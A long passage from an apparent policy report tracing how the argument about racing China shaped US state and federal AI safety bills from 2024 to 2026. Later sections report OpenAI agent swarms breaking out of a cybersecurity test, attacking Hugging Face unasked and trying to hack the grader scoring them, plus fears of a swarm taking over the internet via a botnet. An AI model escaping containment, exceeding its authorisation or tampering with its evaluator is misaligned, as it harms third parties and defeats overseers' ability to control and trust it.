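Other opponents gave China even less space. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), sent by two trade associations, listed weaker national security last of three harms, after damage to innovation and to California's economy. Meta and Google complained about the effect on California, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* used Europe as its cautionary example. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, House Democrats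 from California feared "unnecessary risks for California's economy".

An *Open Letter* asking for a veto listed 228 signatures, including those of many founders and researchers. Its text is about open-source development, investment and small businesses. China comes up only in the signers' comments. Rahul Sood, the head of a startup, asked Newsom, "Who would you rather win, China or America?"

Legislators changed the bill in August in ways that match the complaints about liability and startups. Ramaswamy had objected that company officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, and the final text requires only an ordinary signed statement. He had also objected that the bill covered companies that adapt an existing model, whatever they spent, and the final text covers only those that spend more than $10 million. Developers also had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving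 "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. These changes would not have addressed a worry about China, because the bill kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the yearly audit.

### Newsom's stated reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention China or any other rival country. He used the word "race" once, writing that "we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy".

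His main objection was that the bill selected models by size. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and did not rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He mentioned harm to innovation only in passing.

He contradicted OpenAI on national security. To those who thought California had no role in regulating such risks, he replied "I disagree", adding that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Press coverage could give a different impression. Michigan Public (2024) carried a report that the bill could burden the state's companies "as Silicon Valley competes in the global AI race", but those were the reporter's words.

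In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi doubted Newsom's explanation, pointing out that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that also covered small models. Thezvi thought the real causes were some mix of worry about the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Wiener, in a statement published by the California State Senate, complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

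If they are right, the veto message is weak evidence of what moved the governor, and the race argument may have reached him through lobbyists. Still, politicians usually hide reasons that would embarrass them, and protecting America's lead over China would have been a respectable reason for a veto. Opponents had made that argument to him in writing, and he left it out, which suggests it had little influence on his decision.

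### What changed in SB 53

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but applies its main duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) leaves out most of what could have delayed a model. It does not require developers to build in a shutdown capability or hire auditors, and it does not forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

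The law still requires large developers to publish and follow a written safety plan, now called a frontier AI framework. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, up from 72 hours in SB 1047, but only 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The law protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

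SB 53 lets each company decide what its plan contains. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company violates the law if it doesn't follow its plan, but it may rewrite the plan at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore legally lower its standards if a rival caught up.

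Some of the weakening happened while SB 53 was before the legislature. According to a separate California Assembly analysis, an earlier version required audits starting in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed that requirement, but they also strengthened the bill by lowering its threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

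In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI used the race argument more openly than it had against SB 1047. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, which did not name the bill. He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would "benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry.

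In the same letter, Lehane wrote that OpenAI intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and that the code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering. This made it hard for him to claim that safety duties in themselves would make America lose its lead. He objected to having to satisfy several regulators at once, and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

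The final law gives him little of this. A developer can follow a federal standard instead of the state's only for incident reports, and only if the federal standard is at least about as strict. A developer cannot follow the European code instead. The law does not exempt Chinese companies, although California would struggle to punish one that did no business there.

Supporters of the bill also spoke of competition, but in a different sense. In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote, without mentioning China, that California was "leading the world" in AI and that more transparency could "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". They justified the high thresholds as a way to spare smaller companies.

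The veto explains much of the difference between the two bills. Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence and had recruited experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help design one. Legislators cited the recommendations of the state's expert working group in SB 53. Even without an argument about China, they had reason to conclude that a bill like the one he had vetoed would fail again.

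### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was also scaled back. The legislature's June 2025 version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it that December, and her office announced maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. The final law uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

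Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 1047 included an audit requirement but was vetoed, and the state's legislators later removed the requirement from SB 53. An auditor checks whether a company does what it has promised, which readers cannot tell from a published plan alone. The company can keep working during an audit, so the audit need not delay a model.

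### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286 should have been one of the easier bills to pass, judging only by the duties it imposed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced it on 19 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *White House moves to kill Utah's AI safety bill*. It used California's two thresholds, and PYMNTS reports that it capped penalties at $1 million. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill added a requirement for a child-protection plan, which covered chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. A House committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote.

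The White House intervened on 12 February with a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026). Officials wrote that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". They did not mention China, a race, national security or any particular duty in the bill.

Officials seem to have been no more forthcoming in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, cites a source who said officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without proposing any change that would make it acceptable. Fiefia said much the same about the memo in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), which reported that nobody had explained what the phrase about the AI agenda meant.

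The phrase could allude to China, since the administration justifies much of its AI policy by the need to win, but officials seem more likely to have objected to any state law on frontier developers, however light. Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws two months earlier, and Sacks had criticized SB 53 for adding to a patchwork of them. If officials had worried that HB 286 would slow developers down, they could have asked for lighter duties or longer deadlines, but they asked for no changes. They were more tolerant of other AI rules. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children, and Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) reports that a separate Utah bill on companion chatbots passed the House while HB 286 was stuck.

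Broadband Breakfast says that HB 286 died in the Senate, but it probably never got there. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) listed it as still waiting for a vote of the full House on 27 February, and Fiefia later withdrew it, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The confusion may come from the memo, which the White House sent to the Senate majority leader. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). McKay backed the bill, but the order of events supports her account, since the bill won a unanimous committee vote before the memo and never got another vote after it.

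The pressure extended beyond Utah. In Florida, the speaker of the House refused to bring up an AI bill that the state Senate had passed and Governor Ron DeSantis supported, and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Another Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), reported that by 9 April officials were asking lawmakers in other Republican states to change their bills. Some Republican state lawmakers resisted, writing in a joint letter quoted in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) that they were "deeply concerned" by the pressure.

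After defying the White House, Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state Senate on 23 June, beating the sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result does not prove that voters supported his AI bill, since they may have chosen him for other reasons.

### How much the argument explains

The California and Utah bills can be compared directly, because their opponents put their objections in writing.

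| Bill | Main duties | Use of the race argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Test models, withhold those with unreasonable risk, hire an auditor every year | Prominent in an investor's public campaign, minor in most letters | Newsom vetoed it without mentioning China |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Explicit in OpenAI's letter to Newsom | Newsom signed it |
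| HB 286 (Utah, 2026) | Publish safety and child-protection plans, report incidents | Absent from the White House memo | Fiefia withdrew it |

The race argument may affect how demanding state laws are more than whether they pass. In California, a bill that could have stopped a model's release failed, while one that required developers to publish plans passed. New York's governor reduced the fines in the state's bill before signing it. The duties that survived are mostly those the race argument is weakest against.

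Other objections also favor a duty to publish over a ban on release. A startup that fears lawsuits and a governor who wants more evidence will both prefer the lighter duty, whatever China does. In 2024 complaints about liability and harm to startups filled far more pages than warnings about China, and the August amendments addressed those complaints. OpenAI pressed the China argument harder in 2025, when the duties were lighter, and Newsom signed that year's bill seven weeks later. The race argument may have helped make strict duties look reckless, but nothing in the letters or the veto message singles it out as the cause.

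Utah does not fit the pattern. HB 286 was about as light as SB 53 but still failed, because the White House opposed it and Republican legislators had reason to listen. Illinois is an exception in the other direction, since it added audits when politicians in Washington were talking about China more than ever. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the next session, and he told a panel in December 2026 that Utah lawmakers were considering whether to require audits too.

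## The attempt to override state AI laws in Washington, 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and March 2026, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried four times to stop states from regulating AI, partly on the grounds that this would protect the American lead. They used a moratorium in a budget bill, an addition to the yearly defence bill, an executive order and a set of recommendations to Congress, none of which became a statute. Since June 2026, a different kind of proposal has led the debate. It would override some state laws but put federal safety duties in their place.

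Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The race argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules slow American developers more than one set would. A uniform federal duty would meet that complaint, so a person can support both preemption and binding rules. The 2025 moratorium, however, included no federal duties to replace state rules.

### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. He contrasted the light regulation of the early American internet with Europe's approach, and asked Sam Altman how much a European-style system of prior approval would hurt America in the race. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz then asked whether Altman would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws. He replied that he was not sure what that meant, but a single light-touch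 federal approach sounded good to him.

Altman's first answer was weak evidence about state laws, since even the vetoed SB 1047 had not required prior approval. He had also changed his mind since 2023, when he proposed to the Senate a federal agency that would license the most capable models.

Within a week of the hearing, House Republicans had put a moratorium into the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Members never voted on the moratorium separately, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. The race argument had therefore probably persuaded fewer members than the 215 who voted for the bill.

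The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules restrict such bills to taxing and spending. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of receiving a share of federal broadband money, so states could keep their AI laws if they gave up that share.

That did not satisfy Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which would have given companies grounds to challenge almost any of these laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and moved to strike the ban. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

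### What the senators said about China

Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy before it blocked state laws. Her concern for creators came from Tennessee, the state she represents, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also spoke of children, and accused the moratorium's supporters of serving technology billionaires.

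Several Republican governors also objected, because they did not want Washington to take away their power to protect their own residents. They wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, about the budget bill on 27 June, and their letter is listed in the record of a later U.S. House hearing.

None of these objections addresses the claim about China. A senator could believe that state laws reduce the United States' lead and still refuse to leave children unprotected for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, came closest to addressing it when she said that Congress could now work on a federal framework that advanced American leadership in AI while protecting consumers. Cruz had not estimated how much time developers lost to state laws, and neither did she.

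The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate the opposition to it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, its remaining supporters lacked the votes to save it and had little reason to go on record for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. In explaining the loss, he listed China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader among those who had hated the moratorium, but he did not mention the Republican governors. The vote shows that the race argument could not keep Republicans united when child safety and states' rights were at stake, but not that 99 senators had rejected the argument.

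### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, using the National Defense Authorization Act, the main defence policy bill. Trump urged Congress to include a single federal standard in it and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. A defence bill suited that argument, and it was likely to pass because Congress passes one every year. But the same coalition objected, including Republican governors and state attorneys general. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure.

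Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. He justified it by citing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband networks. This is the money left over once a state has paid for its networks.

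A president cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out in December 2025. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The length of the lead over China has no bearing on either question, although the race argument could justify signing the order.

Even without a court ruling, the threat of losing money influenced lawmakers in Virginia to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the onerous laws, so states had to guess which laws would cost them money. That uncertainty may have deterred them more than a short list would have.

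Colorado is harder to judge. The state had passed an AI law in 2024 that dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, not with frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added pressure, but Polis had had doubts about the original law since he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it. By contrast, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law after a technology trade group asked him to veto it.

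On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said the framework underscored the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI. EPIC called it "light on protection". A week later two Democratic senators, Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz, introduced a bill to stop the December order from taking effect, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Murphy's office. Murphy said Trump had no national purpose and cared only about the profits of his friends in the industry.

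The framework had no legal force. The administration kept looking for ways to override state laws without Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that existing federal law displaces some state AI laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt them.

### The Great American AI Act

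In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model better at carrying out cyberattacks than any before it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" after the announcement among Trump's officials, who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months. In early June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

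Days later, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had defended the moratorium the year before, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft proposed a much more limited moratorium, a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would not affect state laws on the use of AI. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day.

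Obernolte said the draft "ensures the United States continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan, its other sponsor, said it would position the country to set the global standard. Cruz had used leadership to argue for no state rules and few federal ones, whereas Obernolte and Trahan used it to support one set of binding national rules.

The dispute was about preemption. A federal law is a floor if states may add to its requirements and a ceiling if they may not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling". Trahan's staff wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. For a state that wanted stricter duties, federalizing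 its law would have had the same result as preempting it.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia of Utah, wrote to oppose the freeze. According to Broadband Breakfast, they expected technology companies to "weaponize such a provision in court" against laws it was never meant to cover. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry and labour groups also objected. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

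### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California and New York use. The duties increase with the size of the company (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
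|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million, AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

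Spending matters because a company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers. A company with $100 million in revenue would be exempt from California's main duties, but would count as large under the federal bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI.

The yearly audit checks only whether a company has followed its own framework, which may be weak. The licensed organization must judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. It must report at least every six months and can examine models that the company uses only internally.

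The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Breaches of its transparency duties could cost $1 million per violation for each day they continue. A single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, which is 365 times California's maximum.

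Most of these duties would barely shorten the lead. A developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model, and the official summary mentions no approval it must wait for. The exception is Section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Even without a renewal, a developer could lose 135 days, most of a six-month lead.

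But an order stops only one developer, so if Commerce halted the leading American company, the national lead would shrink only to that of the next American company. The bill also protects developers by making Section 8 the only way any federal official, including the President, can restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. A defender of the race argument who fears a sudden federal shutdown might prefer the bill to current law.

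Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI and their protections for children. Despite the word "new", Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at existing statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. It gives no end date. At a panel in December, Fiefia criticized a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft had a three-year limit.

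The narrower clause won over some of the draft's critics. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption and auditing provisions. The sponsors still talked about rivalry. Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's press release said that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

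### From a ceiling to a floor

The bill then stalled in committee, and in early September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action after the July referral. In August one of its sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee session in September to amend and vote on the bill. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he wanted to add language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

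On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a new summary that changes Section 9 to "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger state protections in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

For example, California usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. The July bill would replace both states' reporting duties with the federal one. If the federal rule were a floor, its 72-hour deadline would replace California's longer one, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. Comparing whole laws would be harder, because a state might require faster reports but weaker audits than Congress, and somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

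A floor also gives up most of what the industry wanted from preemption, because companies would face a national minimum and, in some states, further duties. Schruers told the December panel that preemption was not an objective for its own sake and that "the real question" was whether the country had a harmonized approach. His trade association estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers the economy as a whole. It does not measure how much time a frontier developer loses to a safety law, so it does little to support the claim that state safety laws help China.

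Obernolte has not agreed to the change. Politico reported in November that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. People who expect a decisive advantage from superintelligence think delay matters most in this part of AI development, so opponents will probably press the race argument harder against the new duties than they did against the old ones.

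### Whether the bill refutes the claim that binding rules are unreachable

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July. It would bind American developers whatever China does, and it includes audits, large fines and a power to stop development. The bill refutes the claim that rivalry with China prevents politicians from even proposing such rules, or keeps every Republican from supporting them. Obernolte's support is especially good evidence because he had backed the moratorium and still says America must lead.

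H.R. 9925 is much weaker evidence that Congress would enact such rules. Congress passes only a few of every hundred bills, and a member risks little by sponsoring one. No committee has voted on the bill, so its opponents have not had to show how many votes the race argument could win them. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Trahan will have to introduce a new one.

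The support from both parties was also part of a trade, in which Republicans accepted federal duties in a bill that removed state ones. Obernolte has held back now that the bill would leave stricter state laws in place. His July sponsorship shows that he would accept binding audits in exchange for a ban on stricter state laws, but it is still unknown whether he would accept them without one.

The lack of a law does not prove the opposite claim either. The bill was less than five months old in early December, an election took up part of that time, and the recorded disputes were mostly about preemption. Showing that rivalry with China caused the delay would require finding members who accepted the rest of the bill but refused to support it because of China.

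Passing a new bill would be harder. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and neither house has the two-thirds Democratic majority needed to override a veto. They would therefore need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's acceptance, and his officials called Utah's lighter HB 286 "unfixable" in February. Keith reported that at the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and Butler did not expect a signed bill in that time. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

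## The calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026 and the answer that China would win

While the FRONTIER Act waited in committee, the companies that defenders of the race argument want to protect were asking for limits on themselves. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

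### What the companies and their employees asked for

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

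Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers acknowledged no single company could risk slowing down alone. This is the race argument on a smaller scale, because a company that slows down loses ground to its American rivals just as a country that slows down loses ground to China. A federal law would solve the companies' problem by binding them all at once, but it would not bind Chinese developers, so the employees wanted an international framework. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the statement and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

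On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The company had told California in 2024 that it preferred federal regulation to state laws, so the call was partly consistent with its earlier position.

Amodei published his essay three days later. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly controlled swarm would do. He feared that a more capable swarm, perhaps only six to 12 months away, could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

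His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the proposal, as the blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

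In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. It would also include measures to pace progress more generally. Amodei opposed broad preemption of state laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The race argument applies most directly to the speed limits because they would slow development itself, whereas embedded evaluators could work while the company continued its work.

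The companies had commercial reasons to make these proposals. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leading company can benefit from a rule that slows everyone and keeps it ahead. But the proposed duties would still burden the companies, which had usually been the ones warning that safety duties would make America lose its lead.

### Amodei's conditions for China

Amodei accepts much of the race argument. He wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. A slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would therefore combine a slowdown with limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a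 model on the answers of a stronger one).

Amodei needs those conditions because a slowdown could delay American companies by more than their lead over China. He hopes it would give researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If China is seven months behind and keeps its pace, a one-year American delay would let Chinese companies reach the critical level five months before American ones, and a two-year delay would put them 17 months ahead. With a delay that long, coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead, as Amodei says it can, only if China slowed down too. China might do so by agreement, because of the restrictions he wants, or because its laboratories had less American work to copy.

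These routes may conflict, because a government that asks China to join a slowdown while keeping Chinese companies short of chips is asking Beijing to agree to stay behind. Alberto reports that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global governance.

Others objected that Amodei had conceded too much to the race argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and engineers matter too, he writes. If AI becomes powerful enough to make them irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States could still control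 it. This objection is strongest against the decisive-advantage version of the race argument. Amodei would presumably answer that the slowdown is meant to give researchers time to solve the control problem.

### Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected the slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In Ireland on 13 September, he said that "whoever wins AI wins". He applied this race argument to the whole idea of slowing down, even though Amodei's first step would barely have slowed anyone.

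Trump had used the same reasoning in the spring against a much weaker measure. In May he postponed signing an order on government reviews of new models because he worried that it could weaken America's technological edge, Newsday (2026) reported. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a lighter version that cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

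If every company had waited the full 90 days, a seven-month lead in released models would have shrunk to four months. A 30-day wait would leave six. But both versions were voluntary, so a company in a hurry could have declined. The race argument probably helped to weaken the order, though lobbying may have contributed as much. Politico, as quoted by Semafor, called the shorter period the AI industry's "latest victory" in avoiding federal oversight.

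### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump now prefers the name "super intelligence" to "AI"). The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

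The one-page text describes four layers of control inside each company:

- Staff monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and make sure that the models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

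The Accord imposes no legal duty or penalty. The companies choose their own auditors, since the government appoints none, and the text specifies no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass. The FRONTIER Act would close that gap for the largest developers by having a licensed organization judge whether their precautions are adequate. The four layers also omit the main thing Amodei wanted, a limit on the pace of development.

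Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). But the Accord also says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

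That sentence makes the Accord a problem for anyone who opposes audits on the grounds that China would win. If companies have time for outside audits under a promise, the same audits should take about as much time under a statute. The statute would also bring penalties and legal disputes, and leave companies less free to change course. A defender of the race argument has to show that these differences would slow the companies down.

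### The AI Kill Switch Act

The summer's incidents also gave momentum to a proposal for binding rules. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the House. They acted after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. But Lieu's published draft dates from 13 July, before the admission, so the admission can explain the bill's timing better than its contents.

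Under that draft, the law would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would cover only systems developed with computing power that cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

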